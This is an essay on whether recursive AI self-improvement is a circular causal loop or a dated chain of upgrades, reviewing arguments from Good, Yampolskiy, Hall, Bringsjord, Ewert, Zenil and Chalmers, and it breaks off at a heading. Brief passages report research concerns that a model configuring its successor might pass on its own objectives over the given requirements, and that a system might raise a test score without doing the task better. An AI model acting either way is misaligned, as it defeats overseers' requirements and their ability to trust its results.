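# Is self-improving AI a causal loop or a sequence of upgrades?

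## What a causal loop is, and what self-improving AI means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help create better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds the idea in the 1959 work of I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. Good called it an "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

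Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good thought that an explosion of intelligence would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes his argument in full.

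Self-improvement looks circular to some critics. A machine becomes more intelligent by designing improvements to itself, but designing them seems to require the intelligence they are supposed to provide. Yampolskiy mentions a related worry, that the process needs more than human ability to start, and calls it a kind of "Catch 22". Whether the process is really circular depends on what kind of loop is meant, and people who write about AI use the word "loop" for at least four things.

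### Four things called a loop

A closed causal loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting event, so that the event is among its own causes. The standard examples come from time-travel stories. In *Time Travel* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013), a traveller steals a time machine from a museum, rides it into the past and donates it to the same museum, and nobody ever builds it. In Lewis's *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), an older self tells a younger self how to build a time machine, which the older self knows only from having heard the same explanation when younger. Each event on the loop has a cause elsewhere on the loop, but the question of where the knowledge first came from has no answer.

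Lewis thought such loops strange but possible, and no more inexplicable than the Big Bang or the decay of a tritium atom. The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that chances and frequencies inside a loop would not match as the law of large numbers requires, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records two replies that this fails to prove loops impossible. Whether or not loops are possible, they need either some causal links that run from later to earlier, as in Lewis's account, or a universe with the unusual geometry that Kurt Gödel described, in which an ordinary rocket can arrive in its own past. A laboratory that uses one model to help train the next has neither backward causal links nor that geometry.

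A feedback loop is far more ordinary than a causal loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define it as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and say that most technologies arguably have such effects. People confuse the two partly because the vocabulary overlaps. The reference page *Feedback* quotes a definition from the communication scholar Marshall Scott Poole in which causal processes "form a closed loop", words that would describe the museum's time machine equally well. Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray, in a textbook passage that Wikipedia reproduces, warn that simple cause-and-effect reasoning about feedback leads to a circular argument. Their warning is about how people reason, and gives no grounds for thinking that a thermostat or an amplifier causes itself.

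Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares an AI system whose only input is its own output to the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker. Salvaggio worries about quality, because such a system would converge on noise. The causes of the howl are easy to trace. Sound leaves the loudspeaker, crosses the room, enters the microphone and comes out louder a few milliseconds later. The howl also has an origin, perhaps a cough or a hum.

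Logical self-reference is a third thing. Some programs, called quines, print their own complete source text. A quine has an active part and a stored description of that part. It prints the description once inside quotation marks, which reproduces the stored part, and once without them, which reproduces the active part. The logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general theorem, that a programmer can write any program as though it had access to its own full text. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) connects this to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, which have the same two parts, a working automaton and a tape that holds its description. Von Neumann insisted that there was "no question of producing matter out of nothing", and his machine assembles its copy from a supply of loose parts.

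Self-reference of this kind is a relation between a description and the thing it describes, like a floor plan that hangs in the building it shows. It doesn't reverse cause and effect, but it may still matter for RSI. Zhang and colleagues argue that a system probably needs an adequate description of itself before it can improve itself completely and without help, and they find no evidence that present language models have one. If they are right, this lack of self-knowledge limits some routes to improvement in practice, though causes still precede their effects on every route.

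Finally, the AI industry uses "closed loop" to mean development with no human in it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, distinguish three degrees of human involvement: a person reviews each change, a person audits the outcomes of changes that an automatic signal has already scored, or no person is involved. Only the last counts as closed. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they survey, a human has one of the first two roles. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the phrase slightly differently, for a system that proposes a change, evaluates it, keeps it if it works, and then takes part in the next cycle in its modified form. Closing the loop in either sense changes who does the work, but the work must still come before its result.

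### From a circle to a chain

The feedback loop behind recursive self-improvement (RSI) can be drawn as two boxes, "AI capability" and "AI research", with an arrow each way. This diagram is circular only because it leaves out the dates. A dated version has an arrow from the capability of 2025's models to the research done in 2025, and another from that research to the capability of 2026's models, so no box appears twice.

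The same step in symbols needs one letter for the system and one for the design process. Let x(t) stand for version t of the system, including everything about it that affects its design work, and let f stand for the process that turns one version into the next:

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

Suppose that people built version 1. Then the next two versions are:

x(2) = f(x(1))

x(3) = f(x(2)) = f(f(x(1)))

Version 3 depends on version 2, which depends on version 1, which depends on people. No version depends on itself. The paradox requires a different formula, x = f(x), which doesn't distinguish earlier versions from later ones. Read literally, that formula describes a system that the design process leaves unchanged, so it doesn't describe improvement.

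Engineers routinely unfold loops in time. A recurrent neural network, which feeds its own earlier state back into itself, is usually drawn with a loop. Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* shows the same network unfolded in time, with each recurrent connection running from one time step to the next.

Real self-improvement is messier than a fixed f, because the design process may change as well. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, allow for this by putting a version number on everything:

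X(k+1) = I(k)(X(k); Φ(k))

Here X is whatever is under improvement, I is the improver (the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes), and Φ is the feedback that guides it. The interesting case is the one where the improver works on itself, so that I takes the place of X:

I(k+1) = I(k)(I(k); Φ(k))

This is about as close to self-causation as the subject gets, but the improver on the left is still a later version than the one on the right. The chain also has inputs from outside, represented by the term Φ: test results, human judgements and signals from the environment. One could add chips and electricity.

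Economists often write such models without separate steps, but the level of a quantity still takes time to affect itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the rate of algorithmic progress at each instant depends on the current level of algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a developer needs to reach a given performance). The current level determines only how fast the level is changing now, and that change adds up to a higher level later. Their diagrams have a special symbol for this accumulation.

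The chain also doesn't have to be a single line. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) distinguishes sequences, trees and graphs of versions. In a tree, a new version can branch off from an archived ancestor instead of from the latest model. The archived copy exists in the present and any version built from it comes later, so branching from it is not a return to the past, though it may look like one.

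All this removes the circle but doesn't determine how fast the AI improves. The table applies four different rules, each of the form x(t+1) = f(x(t)), to a first version with a score of 1.

| What f does | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubles the score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Covers half the remaining distance to 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
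| Loses a tenth | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The third rule has a counterpart in software. Yampolskiy describes an optimising program applied to its own source code. The first pass might make the program 20% faster and the second 3%. After a few more passes the gain falls to zero, and the program has reached the point where x = f(x).

So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or another input becomes a bottleneck. In their model, the outcome depends on one number, the percentage by which progress speeds up when the level of technology rises by 1%, with outside inputs such as human labour held fixed. The two-box drawing is the same whatever that number is. Below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology advances. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1, the growth rate keeps rising.

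### What "recursive" and "self" refer to

Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI), partly over what has to improve. Yampolskiy distinguishes software that only changes its own code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection, from software that gets better at a task. He reserves "recursive" for a system that "gets better at getting better". Liu and colleagues also stress that a more capable agent is not necessarily better at making improvements.

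*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) proposes testing that difference by giving the old and updated improvement procedures the same starting system, experience and budget. The improvement is recursive only if the updated procedure produces the better robot system. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts two terms from Duan and colleagues. Structural recursion means that an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, and effective recursion means that the change also leads to better successors. A system can have structural recursion without effective recursion, so evidence that an AI rewrote its own improvement code is weak evidence that it will keep improving.

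Other definitions depend on who does the work. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and write that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had used it in a much weaker sense, for AI that helps to speed up AI research, while also reporting Clark's estimate of a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. RSI is already under way in the weaker sense but is still a forecast in the stricter one. Cunningham and colleagues note that the loosest definitions would include almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Any claim about RSI therefore has to state how much of the work people still do.

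The word "self" is harder to define. Yampolskiy observes that if most of the source code changes from one generation to the next, it is unclear what "self" refers to, and he suggests, perhaps half-jokingly, reading the abbreviation as "recursive source-code improvement". The difficulty is smallest for a system that edits its own files. An AI agent consists of a model plus a harness, meaning the instructions, memory, tools and control code around the model. The agent can rewrite parts of its harness while the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same, so the model clearly persists through the change.

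When a system instead trains a new model, the new model has its own weights, and the old one can still run beside it. The line of descent continues, along with any code, data and methods the builders reuse. Yampolskiy describes a system that tries to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals, which fits this case better than the word "self" does.

People and AI systems in a laboratory can also work together to improve the laboratory's products. Yampolskiy calls this indirect RSI and doubts that it is self-improvement at all, because the scientists themselves are not enhanced. AI development works this way today. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose most of the goals.

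Deciding whether an AI keeps the same identity as it improves does not settle whether its self-improvement is a causal loop. In his account of time travel, Lewis held that the stages of a person belong together because change between them is mostly gradual and each stage depends causally on the one before. By that standard, an agent that edits one file a week would probably remain the same agent, and a model with freshly trained weights would be a doubtful case. A woman who learns Greek at forty improves herself and remains the same person, but she is not her own cause, because her earlier efforts caused her later knowledge.

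Identity may still matter for safety. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether a model that can configure its successor trains it as a continuation of itself, makes it a subordinate, or hands it to the operator. A model that regards its successor as another self might pass on its own objectives instead of following the requirements it was given.

### Three questions inside the word "gradual"

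The usual reply to the paradox is that self-improvement is gradual, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn, as Chalmers puts it in *The Singularity*. "Gradual" can mean that nothing causes itself, that each step is small, or that the steps do not come faster and faster. Each of these claims needs separate support.

The dates of the systems are enough to show that self-improving AI is not a causal loop, since each system exists before the one it designs. This would be true even if a chess program designed, in a single step, a machine that outdid every scientist alive. Such a leap might be wildly implausible, but the objection would be about what a chess program can design, not about circular causes.

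The size of each step depends on how it is measured, and small steps can still add up to fast change. If each generation, meaning one full pass from a designer to a working successor, is 10% better than the last, eight generations more than double the starting level. That takes eight years if each generation takes a year, but only about two months if each takes a week.

Acceleration is also a separate question, since the time per generation can shrink or grow while the steps stay the same size. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces a passage in which Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not settle how large the steps will be or show a fault in the idea that one machine can design another.

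## The argument that a machine cannot design something better than itself

A sceptic can accept that every version of an AI comes after the one that built it, and still deny that any version could build a better one. This objection is about ability rather than the order of events. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A designer can give a system only those abilities that the designer already has.
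2. A better system has at least one ability that its designer lacks.
3. So no designer can make a system better than itself.

Yampolskiy, who collects arguments against recursive self-improvement without endorsing them all, presents a version of this one as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites its own code and the new version can. The old program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem. The old program could therefore solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent "would already be as capable as that new agent".

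The proof depends on two meanings of "can solve". A program can solve a problem in the narrow sense if its present code would do it within a set time, such as an hour, and in the broad sense if it would eventually solve it by any route, including building another machine. In the narrow sense, the old program can't solve the problem and the new one can, which is not a contradiction. In the broad sense, the old program could solve the problem all along, so the starting assumption that it couldn't was false. For example, a man who can't lift a car with his hands can build a jack. He could always lift cars in the broad sense, but the jack is still an improvement. People who talk about better AI usually mean better in the narrow sense.

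Yampolskiy also mentions a comparison with perpetual motion, in which a machine cannot produce extra intelligence, just as it cannot produce extra energy. The comparison holds only if there is a conservation law for intelligence, and nobody has found one. Energy used by one machine is no longer available to another, but a chess program can be copied without weakening the original.

### An older principle about causes

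The premise that a designer can pass on only what it has resembles a principle in René Descartes's *Meditations* (1641). Descartes held that the "efficient and total cause" of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He used the principle to argue that his idea of an infinite God could only have come from God. He also applied it to machines, writing that someone who has the idea of a very intricate machine must have seen one, know a great deal of mechanics, or be clever enough to invent it.

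Even if the principle is true, it gives the sceptic little help. Descartes's scale of reality has only three levels: an infinite being at the top, then finite things, then the qualities of finite things. A pocket calculator and a supercomputer are both finite things, so neither has more reality than the other. The principle is also about the total cause, which for a new AI model includes its designer, its training data, its chips and the tests it went through, so no single contributor has to contain everything in the result.

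Critics in Descartes's time objected that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which are not alive. Their biology was wrong, but Darwin later supplied a much better example. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the variation. Over many generations, this process produced eyes without anyone understanding optics. In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, thought it absurd that a perfect machine could come from a maker who did not know how to make it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later accepted MacKenzie's complaint as a fair summary of Darwin's discovery and called the result "competence without comprehension".

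Evolution is better evidence that intelligence can be produced than that it is easy to produce. Chalmers discusses a warning from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, and that only the inhabitants of those planets could ask how likely it was. He agrees with them that octopuses, whose intelligence evolved separately from ours, are some evidence that it was not extremely unlikely. The odds hardly matter to the sceptic's premise, since one lucky success is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen.

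### The bootstrap fallacy

A different objection comes from experience with real programs. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes a dictum, popular among AI researchers and cognitive scientists, that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a "bootstrap fallacy". Researchers had tried for decades to build such a machine, but their programs always stopped improving at some disappointing level. This objection is weaker than the three-line argument above, because it allows a machine to build a better one several times before progress stops.

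Hall uses "universality" for a level of ability from which a program can improve itself without limit. Human-level intelligence might fall short of it. People might then build an AI that is their equal, and that AI might build another equal, and so on with no progress. Hall expected the same software to run 1,000 times faster ten years after the first human-level AI, fast enough to read a book in one second, but the added speed might not raise the limit on what it could learn.

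He sets out three arguments for the critics. First, animals such as crows and dolphins learn only certain kinds of things, and chimpanzees will never create a chimp-level AI however long they work at it. Second, people learn quickly in childhood and then slow down, and nobody's intelligence shows runaway growth. The third argument comes from experience with AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop listed self-improvement among seven topics for the new field, but in the following decades, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside a predefined area, and the more general programs "learned" only when someone programmed them. Even Eurisko, one of the most promising of these programs, stalled.

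The argument from inductive bias is more theoretical. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some explanations to others before seeing the data. Every learner needs one, because infinitely many explanations fit any set of observations. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrows what the learner can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful must also be limited.

Hall has several replies. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that finds any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can run it exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever closer approximations. No factory had ever reproduced itself, but living cells do, so the lack of an engineered example proves little. And if evolution had the same problem as the stalled programs, it should have stopped at single-celled life.

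Hall finds the reply based on the scientific community most compelling. A single scientist has a limited memory, gets set in their ways and eventually dies. The community overcomes these limits, and has replaced one framework with another many times. It has even learned things that conflict with inborn intuitions, such as that the ground is part of a planet moving through space. This also answers the argument from inductive bias, because scientists have different biases, and eventually somebody's bias fits the facts. Hall's example of a useful maverick is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of geology. If engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so Hall concludes that universality is possible.

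This is a good reply to the claim that nothing has ever kept improving. It doesn't show that improvement has no limit, because growth that has lasted a few centuries could still stop. Science also grew by adding people, instruments and observations, so it isn't an example of a mind improving by thought alone. Still, a group can clearly reach knowledge that none of its members had. Something like Hall's machine community now exists. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents working in tandem to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question that people had posed about the equations of fluid flow.

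Later events have weakened the argument from experience the most. Even Hall, one of the optimists, predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. But programming became one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well. Hall also expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared, because it would require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

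### Higher levels of machine

Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thinks runaway self-improvement is mathematically impossible. In the Mind Matters interview *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, he says that a machine at one level cannot create a machine at another level because of the mathematics of computation.

The levels come from computability theory, which classifies machines by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers are all at the level of the Turing machine, Alan Turing's simple model of a computer. No machine at this level can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. A machine that could solve it would be at a higher level.

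Bringsjord is right that an ordinary program can't write a program that solves problems no ordinary program can solve. If it could write one that solved the halting problem, for example, then running the first program followed by the second would be a single ordinary computation that solved the halting problem, which no ordinary computation can do.

To conclude from this that an intelligence explosion is impossible, Bringsjord must assume that greater intelligence means a higher level. Chalmers denies this. If people are at the level of ordinary computers, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that level. Chalmers adds that the theorem only covers machines that work with their own resources plus digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no computer can reproduce, an AI that could handle physical objects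 might build something that uses those processes.

Bringsjord thinks that without a change of level the only possible improvement is in speed, which has little to do with intelligence. Nobody knows how quickly Aristotle worked out his logic, and Rembrandt's reputation doesn't suffer because he painted more slowly than Picasso. But programs at the same level, such as a spell-checker and a theorem prover running on the same laptop, differ in far more than speed. Speed can also determine whether a task is feasible, since a better method can shorten a search from billions of years to an afternoon.

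He also named tasks he thought machines would fail at, such as writing a coherent 500-word story from a single sentence. Language models now do this routinely.

### Can a weaker mind produce a stronger one?

Winston Ewert, a programmer and supporter of intelligent design, also starts from the halting problem, but he thinks that human reasoning may well be a computation. He points out that many questions can be restated as questions about whether a program halts. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first number that isn't. Knowing whether this program halts would settle the conjecture. People can answer such questions for some programs but not for others, so Ewert calls the human mind a partial halting detector.

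Ewert (2024) argues in *Programmer* that an accurate partial halting detector can only come from a more powerful one. If so, people can never build an AI that matches them, no AI can build one even slightly better than itself, and evolution could not have produced the human mind. Ewert instead traces the mind to "a non-computational form of intelligence", much as Descartes traced his idea of God to God.

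No program can solve every halting problem, but that theorem doesn't include the claim that a halting detector can only come from a stronger one. Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025) reports that Ewert himself regards this claim as a novel conclusion. In the podcast interview *The Human Mind's Sophisticated Algorithm And Its Implications* (Mind Matters, 2025), he also grants that one can always extend a detector by adding another pattern for it to recognise.

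A machine can make such an extension to itself. Suppose that a detector works by proving things from a fixed list of true axioms, which include basic arithmetic, and that a program searches for a contradiction in those axioms and stops if it finds one. Since the axioms are true, the search never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the detector cannot prove this. The detector can write a successor that has one extra axiom, namely that this search never stops. The successor is accurate, and it settles every question that the old detector settled and at least one more.

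So a weaker detector can produce a stronger one through a mechanical change, even with no time limit. The old detector can't prove from its own axioms that the new axiom is true, which makes it difficult to trust the successor but doesn't prevent the old detector from making it. This difficulty is related to Löb's theorem.

Recent mathematics is also a problem for Ewert's argument. Finding a proof is one of his own examples of a halting problem, because a search through all possible proofs stops only if a proof exists. AI agents have now settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which no person had done. Ewert could answer that people would eventually have solved it, but this relies on the broad sense of "can solve", in which nobody can ever build anything better than themselves because they get the credit for whatever it does. His supporters still make the argument, which Intelligent Design the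 Future's *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (2026) broadcast again in August.

### How much a program can add to its own description

Yampolskiy cites another limit, that a program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity. An object's algorithmic complexity, also called its Kolmogorov complexity (K), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

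The limit takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that program p, working without any input, prints program q. One way to produce q is to start from the shortest description of p, unpack it and run it. This takes K(p) bits for the description, plus a fixed number of bits, c, for the instruction "unpack this and run the result". The shortest description of q can't be longer than one that we already have, so:

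K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

Now let q print a third program, which prints a fourth, and so on for n generations. Describing each step separately would cost another c bits every time. It is cheaper to give the first program, the number n and an instruction to repeat the process n times. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so, ignoring a few bits that mark where the number ends:

K(version n) ≤ K(version 1) + log₂ n + c′

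Here c′ is another constant. A thousand generations can add about 10 bits to the description, and a million can add about 20. Yampolskiy credits Matt Mahoney with a proof of the log n result and takes it to mean that RSI software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because description length is a poor measure of intelligence. A file that records a billion coin flips almost certainly has an enormous description length, but it has no abilities. A program that plays perfect chess would fit on a few pages. It would follow every legal line of play to the end of the game and pick the best move, but it would take far too long to finish. A more capable successor may therefore contain almost no new information. It may just be a form of the same information that works in a reasonable time, and computation is enough to produce that.

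The bound also assumes that the chain of programs receives no outside data. If it receives d bits, the limit rises by about d bits.

### What AlphaZero's makers had to know

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a practical test of these arguments. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and a learning procedure. A neural network estimated which moves were good in each position and who would win. A search used those estimates to look ahead, and usually chose better moves than the network's first choice. AlphaZero used this search to play against itself, and training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the actual results. The improved network in turn improved the next search. AlphaZero began with random moves, and within 24 hours it played all three games at a superhuman level.

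Although the trained network consists of millions of numbers, its shortest description is no longer than the training code plus the random numbers from the original run, because anyone who had both could in principle produce the same network again. Training improved the network's play from random to superhuman without breaking the description-length bound.

AlphaZero is also a counterexample to the premise that designers can pass on only abilities they have. Its makers could not play Go at anything like its level. They only had to specify what counts as a win, which is far easier than knowing how to win.

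In his interview with Mind Matters, Ewert complains that the makers of computer simulations of evolution put the answer into the program. His example is a program by Richard Dawkins that evolves the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel", which Dawkins had given it as the target. Ewert is right about that program, which could only find what its author already knew. His complaint doesn't apply to the rules of Go, because they don't contain a list of strong moves.

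Bringsjord sets chess aside because a fixed algorithm could solve the game completely. Klainerman is more concerned that AlphaZero improved only within a framework that people had designed. He asks whether beating its engineers at chess or Go really makes it more intelligent than they are. It probably doesn't in any general sense, and AlphaZero didn't design a successor either. But the premise was that a designer cannot pass on an ability it lacks, and a single ability that AlphaZero has and its engineers lack is enough to refute that.

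Training improves a model by reducing a score called a loss function, and Klainerman asks what loss function would have led to the discovery of calculus or quantum mechanics. Nobody has a good answer. He expects that major improvements to AI that need new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future. Much AI research, however, is closer to Go because it has a measurable goal. An engineer who wants a faster training program can measure how long it takes to run, and can improve it without a discovery on the scale of quantum mechanics.

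### Von Neumann's threshold

John von Neumann thought the sceptics were right about simple machines. A stamping press makes parts that are much simpler than itself. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, von Neumann proposed a critical size below which "the process of synthesis is degenerative", so that machines build only simpler machines. Above that size, synthesis can become "explosive", and each machine can produce others that are more complex and capable than itself.

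His self-reproducing machine, which builds whatever its tape describes and then copies the tape, shows how a child could have more parts than its parent. If someone adds a description of a mechanical arm to the tape, the machine's child will have an arm even though the machine has none. The child also gets the longer tape, so its own children will have arms too. An accidental change to the tape can have a similar effect, though most accidents do harm. This is consistent with the description-length bound, since the extra information came from whoever or whatever changed the tape.

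Von Neumann's threshold concerns a machine's complexity, and we can't infer from it how intelligent an AI has to be to improve itself. Yampolskiy guesses that the AI needs roughly human-level intelligence, though he doesn't rule out a lower level. He also mentions a reason to think that even human level is too low: people have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

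Klainerman compares the problem to trying to make life from ordinary chemicals. Over seventy years, chemists have made substantial progress on specific components, but they can't yet get the components to sustain one another in a working cell. In his view, AI systems that improve particular parts under human direction are similarly far from a self-sustaining process. The comparison is a fair warning about fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, but it applies less to a laboratory where people and AI work together, because the people can supply whatever the AI lacks. The laboratory as a whole may be able to sustain its own improvement even if the AI alone can't.

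### Ceilings, tests and self-knowledge

Several of the limits that Yampolskiy reviews are ceilings on intelligence. Every computer needs matter and energy, and physics limits how fast it can run. Some problems, such as checkers, have a perfect solution that cannot be improved. Others are unsolvable for any machine. Yampolskiy thinks that we are probably very far below these ceilings. A machine that stopped improving at one of them would still look superintelligent to us.

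Another limit is how well a system could tell whether a change was an improvement. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has some interesting property, such as being very intelligent. Engineers mostly avoid this problem because they only need to test the particular programs they built for a purpose. A harder problem is that most changes involve trade-offs. One version may be better at chess and another at poker, and nobody has a good test for general intelligence far above the human level.

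Yampolskiy also worries about bugs. A small error that does no visible harm can pass from one version to the next, where other errors add to it. Eventually the software may break down or start to misjudge the quality of its successors. This problem doesn't depend on any theorem, and it could stop a real system.

Another difficulty is that perhaps no system is clever enough to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. Yampolskiy calls this the "Munchausen obstacle", after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Improving a system could even make it harder for the system to understand itself, if its complexity grows faster than its ability to analyse that complexity. A complete model of itself would also fill the system's whole memory and leave no room to record the results.

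The AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised a similar objection, that designing a greater-than-human intelligence requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replies that engineers might copy a brain in physical detail first and understand it later by experimenting on the copy. He adds that artificial evolution and machine learning might reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one. AlphaZero's makers built a superhuman Go player without a complete theory of how people play Go.

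### Models that learn from their own output

The objection has taken a new form because language models learn from text and generate a growing share of the world's text. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, studies a chain of models. A share α of each model's training data comes from outside the chain, and the previous model generates the rest. Zenil proves that if α shrinks towards zero, the models degrade in two ways.

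Models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety, because a finite sample misses rare things. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, and its successor trains on 500 of the model's sentences. There is about a 61% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and can't pass it on.

The models also drift. Let m(t) be the average of some feature in the output of model t, such as sentence length, and let m* be its true average in the world. Each round of training adds a small random error:

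m(t+1) = (1 − α) m(t) + α m* + error

The outside data pull the average back towards the truth. If α is 0.1, the variance of m(t) levels off at about five times the variance of a single error. If α is 0, nothing pulls the average back, and after 100 generations the variance is 100 times that of a single error.

Zenil sees a general rule behind both results, the data processing inequality. Under this rule, processing data can't increase the information it carries about its source. Eric Holloway had already used the rule against the singularity in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* He argued that AI can only reduce the information in its data, so progress depends on more data and faster chips and would soon reach "peak AI".

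The inequality is correct, but information in this sense is different from usable knowledge. The axioms of arithmetic determine every theorem that follows from them, so a proof adds no information of this kind. Mathematicians still spent more than 350 years looking for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A system can likewise gain a great deal of usable knowledge through long computation on data it already has.

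Zenil also states that the collapse results don't apply if α stays above some fixed level. In an idealised model, the chain then converges to the true distribution instead of degrading. Besides text written by people, the outside share can include anything whose correctness doesn't depend on the model, such as the outcome of a simulation, feedback from the environment or the verdict of an external checker. AlphaZero trained on its own games without collapsing because the rules of the game determined the winner.

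So the results count against RSI only if self-improving systems stop receiving such signals. Zenil thinks strong versions of the singularity assume this, because they describe systems that need less and less input from people or their surroundings. But a system that no longer needs people could still get signals from its surroundings, as a laboratory with no staff would if it ran and timed its code, checked its proofs and measured its chips. Each pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit of information, so a million tests could supply up to a million bits, whereas a sealed chain of programs could add only about 20 in a million generations.

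The quality of the tests matters more than whether people are involved. Zenil points out that open-ended subjects have no perfect checker. If the checker is itself a trained model, it can degrade in the same way as the model it checks, and if it is a simple score, a system can learn to raise the score without doing the task better. Self-improvement should therefore be easiest in areas such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the work, and harder where success is a matter of judgement. Fresh human data can't replace good tests, because a model that matches human writing perfectly has only learned to write like people. To improve further, it has to try things people haven't written down and test which ones work.

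## The reply that each designer need only build a slightly better one

A machine that can build one better machine may still be unable to start a long series of them. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually reply that each designer only has to build a slightly better designer, and that enough slight improvements add up to a large one. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version of this reply in 2010, when he set out what has to be true for the series to continue.

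He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. What he calls AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
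4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He adds the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He keeps this definition narrow because if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the conclusion would be trivially true.

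He bases the first premise on the possibility of copying a brain, and on evolution. If a process without foresight could produce human intelligence, people should be able to produce it faster.

### From human level to slightly above it

The step from human-level AI to AI+ depends on how people make the human-level system. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers who have trained one system can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

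This is why a single lucky design would not be enough. Suppose a laboratory stumbles on a human-level program and has no idea why it works. It can run a thousand copies of the program, but it may have to wait for another fluke to get a better one. If it had used an extendible method, building the first program would also have given it ideas for how to build the next.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needs only a small extension, from human level to slightly above it. He doubts that any one method would lead to superintelligence, and expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

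Someone could still deny that even the small extension is possible, arguing that people are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that the most intelligent system they can create is exactly as intelligent as they are. Either limit would be a remarkable coincidence, and Chalmers knows of no reason to expect one.

### The step that repeats

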